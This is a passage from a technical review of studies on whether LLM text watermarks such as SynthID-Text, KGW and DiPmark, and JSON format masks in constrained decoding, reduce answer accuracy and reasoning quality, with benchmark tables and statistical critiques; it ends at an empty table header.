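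The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across the five runs. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the difference in accuracy between the watermark without deduplication and no watermark, with a 95% interval.

| Benchmark | No watermark | Watermark, no deduplication | Watermark, deduplication | Gap without deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 41.0 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 40.8 ± 0.9 | −0.4 (−2.2 to +1.4) |
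| GSM8K | 95.9 ± 0.3 | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 95.9 ± 0.3 | −0.3 (−0.7 to +0.1) |
| HumanEval | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 2.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7 | +0.5 (−2.4 to +3.4) |
| MBPP | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.6 | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.4) |
| MMLU | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 0.6 | −0.5 (−2.5 to +1.5) |

Sander and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic harm because the gaps are within about one standard deviation. That test is too lenient, since a standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, and an average of five runs varies less. The conclusion still holds when the gaps are measured in standard errors, where the largest, on GSM8K without deduplication, is only about 1.6. Averaged over the five benchmarks, accuracy changes by −0.2 points without deduplication and by almost nothing with it.

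These results are good evidence against a large loss on these benchmarks, but they can't rule out a loss of about 2 points on AIME, HumanEval or MMLU. The intervals also leave out the noise from the choice of questions. The model is nearly always right on GSM8K and HumanEval, so there are few answers uncertain enough for a watermark to change.

The spread between keys may be the more useful result. Without deduplication, the standard deviation rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on HumanEval and from 0.5 to 1.6 on MMLU. Sander and colleagues suggest that repeated contexts make the output more deterministic. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but an unlucky key could well explain the 93.3% in the earlier single run on HumanEval. Someone who tested only that key would have concluded that the watermark damages code.

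### What user ratings and company tests show about correctness

In Google's live test, users gave almost identical ratings to Gemini responses with and without SynthID-Text. Google assigned requests to the two conditions at random, and the requests were far more varied than those in any benchmark. This is strong evidence that users noticed no difference in general, but much weaker evidence about correctness, because people often ask questions they can't answer themselves.

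Such ratings could easily miss errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a tenth of requests have a checkable answer, that the watermark makes one more in every hundred of those answers wrong, and that half the users who rate a wrong answer notice the error. The thumbs-up rate would then fall by 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05 percentage points. If about 80% of ratings are positive, detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 10 million ratings in each condition. Google had about 10 million responses in each condition, but Dathathri and colleagues calculated the rates only from the responses that users chose to rate.

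They also ran a smaller study in which raters judged correctness directly. Raters compared watermarked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, a small Google model, to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. They showed no significant preference on correctness, coherence, relevance, helpfulness or overall quality. If they preferred one answer over the other in about a fifth of cases, as in the TextSeal study, the 95% interval for the difference in preference rates would be about ±1.6 points. That would exclude a large loss of apparent correctness. But a simple explanation rarely depends on one exact number or a long chain of steps, and a rater who doesn't know the answer can miss an error. Studies of medical and factual accuracy avoid the second problem by checking answers against known ones.

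Anthropic says its internal testing found no impact on the "content, level of creativity, or readability" of Claude's text. "Content" may include correctness, but the company describes neither the tests nor their results, so outsiders can't tell how small an effect the tests could have detected.

For accuracy, Anthropic relies mainly on an argument about how the watermark works. It says that the watermark isn't applied where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =". In the published version of SynthID-Text, however, the model's confidence limits the watermark, whether or not the model is right. If a model gives the correct date of a battle a probability of 60% and a wrong date 40%, the tournament influences which one is chosen. With two candidates per match, the wrong date still comes up 40% of the time on average over keys. The reason to expect no average harm is therefore that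 the watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys, not that it has no effect on factual answers.

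## Testing whether a watermark damages reasoning

Most benchmarks score only the final answer, but a doctor who uses a model's analysis also relies on the steps that lead to that answer. Rieff and colleagues (2026) had a second model audit the reasoning behind answers to medical exam questions. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked whether watermarked models still reported facts correctly from a passage in the prompt. Both studies found damage, the second even under watermarks that in theory leave average accuracy unchanged.

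### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Rieff and colleagues used two sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. MedQA comes from US medical licensing exams and has four options per question. MedXpertQA-MM has five and includes images such as X-rays. They gave MedQA to 11 language models and MedXpertQA-MM to seven models that can also read images. They told each model to explain its reasoning before naming an option.

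The researchers tested KGW, DiPmark, SynthID-Text, Gumbel-max and a newer method, PPL, which gives every token a keyed score and picks the best combination of score and probability, within a limit on how unlikely the text may become. They aimed for the weakest setting at which the detector caught at least 99% of answers, with a false alarm rate of 1%. SynthID-Text reached that level only with more than two candidates per contest, and Gumbel-max only with extra weight on the keyed numbers, so neither kept its distortion-free guarantee. DiPmark kept its guarantee, but the detector caught only 60% of its answers on Phi-4-14B and 30% on Llama-3.1-70B. Its mild side effects in this study therefore partly reflect a weaker signal.

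Accuracy changed little for most combinations of model and watermark. Llama-3.1-70B stayed within two points of its unmarked score under four of the five watermarks and lost 3.1 points under PPL. Two other models of the same size, both specialised in medicine, lost much more, so size alone does not prevent large losses. OpenBioLLM fell from 73.8% to 54.9% under the strongest KGW setting, and UltraMedical fell from 86.6% to 63.1% under the strongest SynthID-Text setting. Scores on the image questions barely changed, but two of the smaller models had little accuracy to lose because they started at about 24%, when guessing among five options gives 20%.

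The audit used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check each answer for invented medical terms, real terms used wrongly, misspellings, made-up patient details, self-contradictions and confident reasoning from a false premise. The model was not told which option was correct or whether the text had a watermark. An answer counted as correct but flawed if it gave the right option and had at least one of these defects.

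| Watermark | Phi-4-14B: accuracy | Phi-4-14B: correct but flawed | Llama-3.1-70B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-70B: correct but flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 11.4% | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| DiPmark | 80.5% | 15.0% | 90.6% | 9.6% |
| Gumbel-max, distortionary | 78.9% | 17.9% | 90.6% | 8.2% |
| KGW | 80.7% | 20.9% | 90.5% | 10.0% |
| PPL | 72.8% | 21.0% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| SynthID-Text, distortionary | 78.2% | 26.3% | 90.9% | 9.3% |

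An accuracy score can miss much of the damage a watermark does. With the KGW watermark, Phi-4's accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance, while the share of correct but flawed answers nearly doubled. Watermarked answers contained errors such as "plutonium channels" for potassium channels and "Pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole.

A single misspelling makes an answer count as flawed, and PPL added 89 misspellings per 100 questions on Llama-3.1-70B, which probably account for most of its rise in flawed answers. SynthID-Text on Phi-4 increased other defects as well as misspellings. Self-contradictions rose from 7.8% to 17.2%, and confident errors from 12.3% to 26.0%.

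A physician checked the judge by labelling 650 outputs without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for confident errors, 0.75 for invented terms and 0.60 for self-contradictions, but only 0.42 for misapplied terms. The evidence is therefore most reliable for confident errors and invented terms.

The large rise in confident errors under SynthID-Text occurred with five candidates per contest. With two candidates, the number Google used in its live test, the detector caught 48% of Phi-4's answers and the rate of confident errors was about 13.7%, against roughly 12% without a watermark. The error rate stayed there with three candidates, then rose to 19% and 25% as detection reached 97% and 99%. Under KGW, it rose gradually with watermark strength. An operator can therefore avoid most of the measured harm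 from SynthID-Text by accepting weaker detection.

DiPmark's result is harder to explain. On Phi-4, the rate of correct but flawed answers rose by 3.6 points, more than three standard errors if the judge read all 2,000 answers. The rate also rose in the other six models audited on MedQA, and the average rise across all seven was about 2 points. On the image questions, it rose in three models and fell in four, and the average change was close to zero. Rieff and colleagues used a single key and don't mention masking repeated contexts, although medical answers often repeat terms. Repeating the test with several keys, with and without masking, would show whether the effect on text is general.

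The watermarked and unmarked answers also made incompatible diagnostic claims in up to 40% of the pairs where both were correct. This finding lacks a control, because two unmarked answers to the same question may also disagree and the study doesn't report how often they do. On the small model MedGemma-4B, the rate was between 32% and 38% under all five watermarks, including the mild DiPmark, which is the kind of uniformity that ordinary variation between runs would produce.

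The sizes of some accuracy losses are also uncertain. For Llama-3.1-8B under SynthID-Text, the main results show a 24-point drop in accuracy at full detectability, while the audit results show a 2-point drop. The two figures may come from different settings.

### One early choice can redirect an answer

Rieff and colleagues suspect that watermarks do the most harm where a model commits to one reading of the evidence. To test this, they wrote the first sentence of the answer to each of three questions about images and had Qwen3-VL-32B continue 200 times, with a different key each time.

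One question concerned a boy whose kidneys became inflamed after an infection. The opening sentence described features of a different kidney disease. Without a watermark, it lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7%, because the model usually detected that the rest of the case didn't fit. With PPL, accuracy was 43.5%. In another question, a helpful opening sentence raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%, but KGW with δ = 3 lowered it to 38.0%.

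The experiment didn't test the watermark without the opening sentence, so we can't tell whether the watermark magnified the misleading hint or made the question harder. The three questions are also unusual. Across all 2,000 image questions, the same model scored 38.5% under KGW with δ = 3 and 38.9% without a watermark. The average can hold steady despite large losses on a few questions, but those losses still affect users who ask those questions.

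### Watermarking only the final answer

Reasoning models write a long trace, usually hidden from the user, before a shorter final answer. An operator can watermark both parts or only the answer. Rieff and colleagues compared the two options on four reasoning models, using KGW at δ = 1, 3 and 5. The table shows MedQA accuracy and the change in total output length at δ = 5.

| Model | Accuracy, no watermark | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, trace and answer | Length, answer only | Length, trace and answer |
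|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 57.2% | −2% | +69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% | +1% | +56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | +1% | +45% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 77.1% | +4% | +36% |

The watermarked traces were longer largely because they repeated themselves. In one trace, the model kept rechecking whether the patient's calcium was low after establishing that it was normal. The judge rated fully watermarked reasoning as less efficient and less precise in its terms, but found that the final answer still followed from it. When only the answer carried the watermark, the judge found no difference from the unwatermarked model on any of its six measures.

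The 17.5-point fall for Qwen-3.5-27B is an exception to the study's general finding that accuracy holds. It is also avoidable, because at δ = 3 the detector already caught 99% of that model's fully watermarked answers and accuracy was 94.0%.

Watermarking only the answer makes the watermark harder to detect. At δ = 3 the detector caught 59% of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, compared with 82% when the trace was watermarked too. At δ = 5 it caught 92%, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Rieff and colleagues call the method "essentially free". That is fair at δ = 3, where no model lost more than 0.7 points, but slightly generous at δ = 5.

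*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonMark, a watermark based on the same idea. It doesn't watermark the trace, but uses it to decide where the answer can tolerate a stronger mark. The program picks out influential tokens in the trace and combines their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, into a single vector. In the answer, green tokens get a larger boost the more closely their embeddings match that vector. Detection works as in KGW.

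They tested it on the mathematics benchmarks AIME and GSM8K. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. Detection is the chance that the detector scores a watermarked AIME answer above an unwatermarked one, so 50% would be no better than guessing.

| Watermark | AIME accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Detection on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 94.0% | |
| ReasonMark | 69.9% | 94.0% | 99.95% |
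| KGW, δ = 2 | 69.2% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Unbiased Watermark | 65.5% | 92.2% | 85.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 52.3% | 90.5% | 83.1% |

ReasonMark's accuracy is unsurprising because a model has normally found its result before it starts writing the answer. Liu and colleagues don't compare ReasonMark with plain KGW applied only to the answer, a comparison that would show what the vector adds. The medical results suggest that answer-only KGW already recovers most of the accuracy.

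The rest of the table is puzzling because the distortion-free watermarks lost more accuracy on AIME than KGW, which distorts the distribution. Unbiased Watermark lost 4.5 points and SynthID-Text, which is distortion-free in its usual two-candidate form, lost 17.7, while KGW lost 0.8. A stronger signal can't explain the larger losses, since both watermarks were harder to detect than KGW. The scores are reported without intervals, and the SynthID-Text configuration isn't stated. In TextSeal's repeated runs, a distortion-free watermark left AIME accuracy almost unchanged. The 17.7-point loss needs replication before anyone treats it as a property of SynthID-Text.

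Watermarks differ in whether they do more harm to long calculations or to multiple-choice answers. *DenMark* (2026) reports tests of five watermarks on LLaDA1.5-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. All five lowered accuracy on the math test GSM8K, from 57.6% to between 51.4% and 53.2%. The paper's own watermark, also called DenMark, lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on GSM8K but only 0.3 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The other four lowered accuracy more on MMLU, by 6.0 to 11.3 points, than on GSM8K.

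### Copying facts from a supplied passage

A wrong answer to an exam question can come from missing knowledge as well as faulty reasoning, so Ye and colleagues put the needed facts in the prompt. Each of their 1,000 questions came with a Wikipedia passage and asked for one or more facts from it. The questions were split equally among numbers, dates and times, names or codes, and descriptions such as "relatively minor". The model answered each question with and without the watermark, using the same settings and schedule of random seeds. The net loss is the share of answers that changed from right to wrong minus the share that changed from wrong to right.

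They matched the watermarks by detectability at a false alarm rate of 1%. The table gives the net loss on Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The last two columns show the effect of two repairs, with each watermark retuned to keep detection at 90%.

| Watermark | 50% detection | 90% detection | 98% detection | 90%, token repair | 90%, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
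| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

GumbelSoft is a version of Gumbel-max designed to give more varied replies. SWEET is a version of KGW that skips low-entropy positions, where the model is nearly certain of the next token. Ye and colleagues found that SWEET still watermarked many factual tokens because their entropy was above its threshold, although one might expect the model to be nearly certain of a number given in the prompt.

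The errors were often easy to overlook. In one answer, a patient's lowest glucose level changed from 78 to "around 73". In another, the court case *Doe v. Smith* became *Doe v. Smithson*, and the sentence with the wrong name had lower perplexity than the correct one.

The watermarks had to be very strong to reach 90% detection on this task. Unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, so the model was nearly certain of most tokens and there were few places where a watermark could easily change the choice. KGW raised perplexity to 12.98 at 90% detection, compared with 3.01 at 50% detection, where the loss was only 2.1 points. The 12.9-point loss is good evidence that a strong KGW watermark harms short factual answers, but longer text with less constrained wording would need a much weaker setting for the same detection rate.

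### Two ways to reach a wrong fact

Ye and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect ways a watermark can cause an error. Suppose a passage gives the date of a meeting as May 12. The watermark may bias the choice of date itself towards "May 21". Or it may first change an ordinary word, so that the answer begins "The session is on" instead of "The meeting is on". The meaning is the same, but the model now continues from different text and may rely less on the passage. They call this indirect effect prefix-induced drift, where the prefix is all the text written so far.

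To isolate drift, they watermarked only the ordinary words and left factual tokens unwatermarked. They then measured how much attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it calculates the next one, went to the part of the passage with the answer. That attention fell as the watermark in the preceding text became more detectable. It also fell when they moved the same question from first to last in a list of three, though much less without a watermark.

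The first repair removes the watermark's effect from every token that corresponds to a fact in the passage. KGW then boosts neither the right date nor the wrong one, although it can still make an ordinary green word more likely relative to both. This repair cut the loss at 90% detection from 12.9 to 2.4 points. The remaining loss was greater later in the answer and, after about 70 tokens, exceeded the loss that the repair removed, which is consistent with drift.

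The second repair increases the model's attention to the relevant part of the passage. Together, the two repairs reduced KGW's loss to 0.9 points at 90% detection, but the loss was still 6.3 points at 98% detection. Both repairs need a passage that contains the answer, so they can't protect facts that come from the model's training or its own reasoning.

The repairs support the explanation less clearly. Extra attention to the right evidence might also help an unwatermarked model, and Ye and colleagues report no such control. The first repair could also improve accuracy even if the watermark had done no damage. Applied literally to Gumbel-max, their formula removes the random numbers from all the factual tokens. Suppose the right date has a probability of 60% and a wrong date from the same passage has 40%. Ordinary sampling picks the wrong date 40% of the time, but without random numbers the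 model always picks the right one.

### Why did distortion-free watermarks lose accuracy?

DiPmark, Gumbel-max and two-candidate SynthID-Text leave the probability of a whole reply unchanged on average over keys, provided no context repeats. Some watermarked openings will then lead the model to a wrong answer, but ordinary sampling produces the same openings just as often. Drift can therefore change individual answers without changing average accuracy. Ye and colleagues nevertheless found a net loss of accuracy for all three schemes, in all three models they tested and at every level of detection.

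Sampling noise doesn't explain it, though the losses are less certain than the published intervals suggest. In an additional test at 90% detection, Unbiased Watermark changed 7.1% of answers from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. For 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.071 + 0.035 − 0.036²) / 1000) = 1.02 percentage points.

The loss of 3.6 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 5.6, not the 3.1 to 3.9 given in the paper. The paper's interval for MorphMark, a variant of KGW, is also too narrow at 11.5 to 13.7; the same calculation gives 9.4 to 14.8. Its interval for TextSeal, 1.8 to 5.8, is about right. None of the corrected intervals includes zero.

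The results also agree across models more closely than expected. At 90% detection, SynthID-style watermarking lowered scores by 2.4 to 2.9 points on the three models, and Gumbel-max lowered them by 3.6 to 4.1. With a standard error near 1 point, the highest and lowest of three independent results would typically differ by about 1.7 points. The models answered the same questions, which may account for some of the similarity, but the losses are still worth recalculating from the individual answers.

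A more likely explanation is how Ye and colleagues changed the watermark's strength. KGW has δ for this purpose, but a distortion-free scheme has no obvious equivalent, and they don't state what they adjusted. Adding tournament rounds to SynthID-Text would preserve the average, but adding candidates would not. For Gumbel-max, the natural choice is temperature, which Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues used in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). In one of their configurations, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.1 increased detection from 35% to 77%.

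A higher temperature causes errors even without a watermark. Ye and colleagues normally used a temperature of 0.7. If a wrong token has a 0.1% probability at that temperature and the right token has the rest, raising the temperature to 1.0 increases the wrong token's probability to about 0.8%. They say the decoding settings were the same in every condition "unless an experiment explicitly varies watermark strength or detectability". It is therefore unclear whether the watermarked runs used a higher temperature than the unmarked ones.

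The losses fit this explanation. For the SynthID-style watermark, the loss on Llama 3.1 8B grew from 0.5 to 2.7 to 4.8 points as detection rose. If every setting had preserved the distribution, accuracy should not have depended on watermark strength. Attention should not have depended on it either, but it fell as detectability rose for all six schemes.

### What a fixed key can do

A benchmark with one secret key can give a misleading result if the same contexts recur across questions. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, showed how serious this can be for KGW. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters, with each watermark tuned so that the detector caught 75% of 50-token texts at a false alarm rate of 1%. They measured each loss as a share of the model's lead over guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a fall from 80% to 75% accuracy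 would count as a 17% loss, because that lead shrinks from 30 points to 25.

In their classification tasks, every prompt ended with the same word, such as "Answer:". The hash depended on that word, so under any one key "Yes" had the same colour in every question, and so did "No". Averaged over keys, KGW reduced the useful accuracy by 10 to 20%. But about 19% of keys reduced the model OPT to guessing on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A tester who used only one of those keys on thousands of questions could have measured this loss precisely and mistaken it for the watermark's average effect.

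The losses were smaller, usually 5 to 10%, on multiple-choice tasks whose options averaged 17 or 34 words. Long options each contain a mix of green and red tokens, so the boosts nearly cancel when the model compares them. Reading comprehension scores fell by up to 15%, and translation scores fell by 5 to 10% under KGW.

In the medical study, Rieff and colleagues similarly told models to end with a fixed phrase, "FINAL ANSWER:", and a letter, so their single watermark key favoured much the same letters each time. The effect is probably small because the preceding reasoning usually makes one letter nearly certain. One could test this by checking whether the watermarked model's new errors cluster on particular letters.

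A fixed key is a less convincing explanation for the losses that Ye and colleagues found under distortion-free schemes. A particular key can raise or lower accuracy, but these effects cancel out on average across keys. Each scheme uses the key differently, so it would be a strange coincidence if the key happened to lower accuracy for several schemes on three models.

Repeated contexts within a reply are unlikely to be the cause either. The decoding settings prevented the model from writing the same three-token sequence twice, so for a scheme that hashes three or more preceding tokens, as SynthID-Text does, no context would repeat within a reply. In common software, this rule also covers the prompt, so it may have made the task harder by stopping the model from copying three tokens in a row from the passage. Liu and colleagues avoided such restrictions in their mathematics tests because the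 restrictions reduced accuracy with or without a watermark. Here the restriction applied to both conditions, but it may have made the models less certain of the right facts and so given the watermark more influence.

### Accuracy at the basic distortion-free settings

The medical study is a partial check because Rieff and colleagues also ran DiPmark, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text at their basic settings, where all three are distortion-free. Averaged over the three schemes and 13 models, accuracy fell by 0.3 points. If about a fifth of answers change between any two runs, chance alone would produce an average within about half a point of zero. The result is strong evidence against a general loss of several points on medical questions like these.

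Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. It lost 4.3 points under Gumbel-max, 5.6 under DiPmark and 1.1 under SynthID-Text. Llama is also the main model in the study by Ye and colleagues, so it may be unusually sensitive to watermarking, perhaps because it tends to repeat itself. But that wouldn't explain their similar results on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Older benchmark results add little evidence. Fernandez and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and general knowledge. Gumbel-max changed the average score by at most 0.1 points, while KGW lowered it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. However, no individual Gumbel-max score differed from the unmarked one by more than 0.6 points, and two ordinary random runs would differ by more than that. The decoding therefore probably involved very little randomness, so a watermark that acts only on the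 random draw had almost nothing to change. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) also reports benchmark scores, but they are for student models trained on watermarked text, which is a different question.

The accuracy losses that Ye and colleagues measured under nominally distortion-free schemes probably come from settings that changed the output distribution. Rerunning their 1,000 questions could settle this. The tester would keep the temperature fixed, use two-candidate SynthID-Text with a stated number of rounds and at least five keys, and run the unwatermarked model twice. If accuracy still fell under every key, the tester would next examine the implementation.

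## Testing whether a required format damages reasoning

A format mask removes some tokens, whereas a watermark shifts the odds between tokens the model could have chosen anyway. The mask's effect therefore depends on how likely the removed tokens were and what would have followed them. Models often score worse when they have to reason in JSON, but researchers disagree on whether the cause is the mask, the instructions in the prompt or the way the answers are scored.

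### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a program needs replies with two fields, "reason" and "answer", where the answer must be "Yes" or "No". The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may hold. Software turns the schema into a finite-state machine, a list of positions in the format with the characters that may come next at each one. The first character must be an opening brace. After that, the format allows almost any text inside "reason" but only "Yes" or "No" inside "answer".

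At every step, the software masks the tokens that don't fit the current position. The model then draws a token from the rest, which moves the machine to its next position. The model can't end the reply until the JSON is complete. Programming languages and other formats with unlimited nesting need a full grammar, but the mask works the same way.

### Masking against conditioning

The mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid reply, but not how likely the model is to write one after that token. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Without the mask, it would finish in the right format after 1% of A openings and 90% of B openings.

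| First token | Unmasked | Unmasked and valid | With the mask | Among valid replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| B | 10% | 9.0% | 10% | 90.9% |

Both openings can lead to a valid reply, so the mask keeps the 90% for A and then forces the model into continuations that it would almost never have written. If we instead let the model write freely and kept only the valid replies, 0.9 out of every 9.9 would start with A, or about 9%. This second procedure is called conditioning. It gives the next token the probability

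q(x) ∝ p(x)·c(x),

where c(x) is the chance that the model, left alone after x, would finish with a valid reply. Masking treats every c(x) above zero as if it were 1.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with five-digit binary strings, in which a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. There are 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should produce 00000 once in 17 valid replies. With the mask, it produces 00000 half the time.

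The simplest way to condition is to generate replies until one is valid. That takes about ten attempts on average in the A and B example, but could take thousands with a strict format. In 2024, Park, Wang and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, an approximation that takes less computation. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes it, their algorithm, ASAp, starts with c(x) too high and lowers it whenever a sample reveals an opening that leads to invalid text. The estimate improves with each sample but needs many samples per prompt to converge, so a single reply gains little.

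The benefit also varies by dataset. *AdapTrack* (2025) measured how closely each method matched the model's own distribution over valid outputs. ASAp did much better than masking on only one of four datasets, the binary strings, while the paper's own method beat both on all four. *GrammarRL* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by training the model to work within the grammar. This raised scores by 9.8 points on average over masking alone, and on two of three tasks it did at least as well as sampling methods that generated ten times as much text.

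Conditioning restores the model's preferences among valid replies, but it can't restore reasoning that the format excludes. In the earlier example, which asked whether 91 is prime, a mask that allowed only "Yes" or "No" cut accuracy from 83% to 62%. Conditioning doesn't let the model try the division either, and it would give the same 62% if the model were equally likely to stop after either word.

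### The reported loss and the replies

The dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested several models with JSON, XML and YAML, three formats for structured data, in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They reported that format requirements reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter requirements reduced it more. dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions differed in more than the constraint.

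Nguyen, Silva and colleagues later found definite faults in the prompts (*Thinking Before Constraining*, January 2026). In the published materials for a task about people swapping objects, two of the three task descriptions listed seven answer options but told the model to choose one of four, and some of the worked examples came from an unrelated dataset. The format instructions were also the same for some tasks and different for others.

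The method of extracting answers could reverse the result. On Last Letter Concatenation, where a model has to join the last letters of four names, Gemma 2 9B scored 39.0% under a JSON mask. When it answered in ordinary text, it scored 9.3% if a fixed search pattern extracted the answer and 56.8% if a second model did. The mask therefore appears to raise the score by about 30 points under the first method and lower it by about 18 under the second. The 18-point gap may be overstated, because an extracting model sometimes corrects an answer, for example by removing stray hyphens.

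### Separating the prompt from the mask

A fair test needs at least three conditions: an ordinary prompt, a prompt that requests the format, and the same format prompt with the mask switched on. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran this comparison in *The Format Tax* on six open models, using four formats and three benchmarks: MATH-500 (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They counted a correct answer even if the reply broke the format.

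The format prompt alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the prompt. Two of them had helped develop grammar-aligned decoding, so the finding suggests their earlier work matters less.

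However, counting significant effects understates how much of the loss the mask causes. If the prompt alone lowers the score by 7 points and adding the mask increases the loss to 13, the combination still counts as one where the loss was present without the mask. The table shows the results for JSON on MATH-500, averaged over three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Change with JSON prompt | Change with JSON prompt and mask |
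|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Here the mask accounts for about two-fifths of an average loss of 11 points. It adds 6 to 11 points to the loss for the two Qwen models and SmolLM3, which is more than chance would be likely to produce with 500 questions and three prompts.

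The clearest harm from a mask occurred in a commercial model, GPT-5.4 nano. With XML prompts, it lost 2.7 points on MATH-500 without a mask and 59.4 with one. Its masked replies were less than half as long and often had a placeholder in the answer field, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem. On one masked XML prompt, the previous model, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. GPT-5.4 nano handled JSON normally, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it only for that format.

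### Strict and lenient scoring

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (October 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about masks in *Constrained Decoding*. They had ten open models solve problems with and without a mask, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and used an eleventh to extract the answers. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a mask can't reduce accuracy.

The proof is short. Let Z₁ be the share of probability on permitted tokens at the first step, Z₂ the share at the second, and so on. A valid reply Y that has probability p(Y) without the mask has

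p(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

with it, where T is the number of tokens. No Z is greater than 1, so the mask can't make any valid reply less likely. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to the final answer after a fixed reasoning trace, but the same arithmetic works for a whole reply with the reasoning inside it. At temperature 0, a reply that would have been valid anyway simply stays the same.

The mask therefore can't lower the score under a strict scorer, which counts only replies that are both correct and valid. It can still lower the score under a lenient scorer, which also accepts correct answers in the wrong format, if the model would often have given such answers without the mask. In the A and B example, the invalid A replies might solve the problem properly in ordinary text, and the mask may replace them with valid but poorly reasoned ones.

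This explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the mask raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while lenient accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If correct answers were equally common in valid and invalid replies, strict scoring would have shown accuracy rising from about 32% to 51%.

Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in code-block markers, although many programs would simply remove them. They also rejected replies that reasoned in ordinary text and put the JSON at the end. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one, because almost none of its unmasked replies met the format.

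Strict scoring may have hidden harm that the mask did to one of the small models. On Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0% when the prompt requested JSON without a mask, and its replies averaged 192 tokens. With the mask, replies averaged 73 tokens and the score rose to 9.8%. The model scored 65.2% when it could reason in ordinary text first. If the long unmasked replies contained similar reasoning, lenient scoring would have shown that the mask greatly reduced accuracy. Rescoring those replies would show whether it did.

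A tester should report both the strict and the lenient score, since each is valid for a different purpose. Developers whose programs crash on invalid JSON need the strict score, while anyone checking whether the model still reasons well needs the lenient one.

The schema can also help by ruling out wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues required answers of exactly four letters on the Last Letter task, which corrected "oya" to "oyaa" in one reply and raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. They also tested the JSON format mask without this requirement, and it never lowered strict accuracy on the task and often left it unchanged.

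### Why plain constrained decoding still lost accuracy

The January paper found that plain constrained decoding, with the mask on from the first token, still did worse than free reasoning on newer models. Its prompts came from the 2024 study and apparently asked for ordinary text ending in "The final answer is", while the mask forced the model to write JSON. In October, the prompt also asked for JSON. The table compares these two setups with a third, in which the model reasons in ordinary text and the mask applies only to the final answer. None of these prompts included worked examples.

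| Task and model | JSON mask, text prompt (January) | JSON mask, JSON prompt (October) | Free reasoning, then JSON (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
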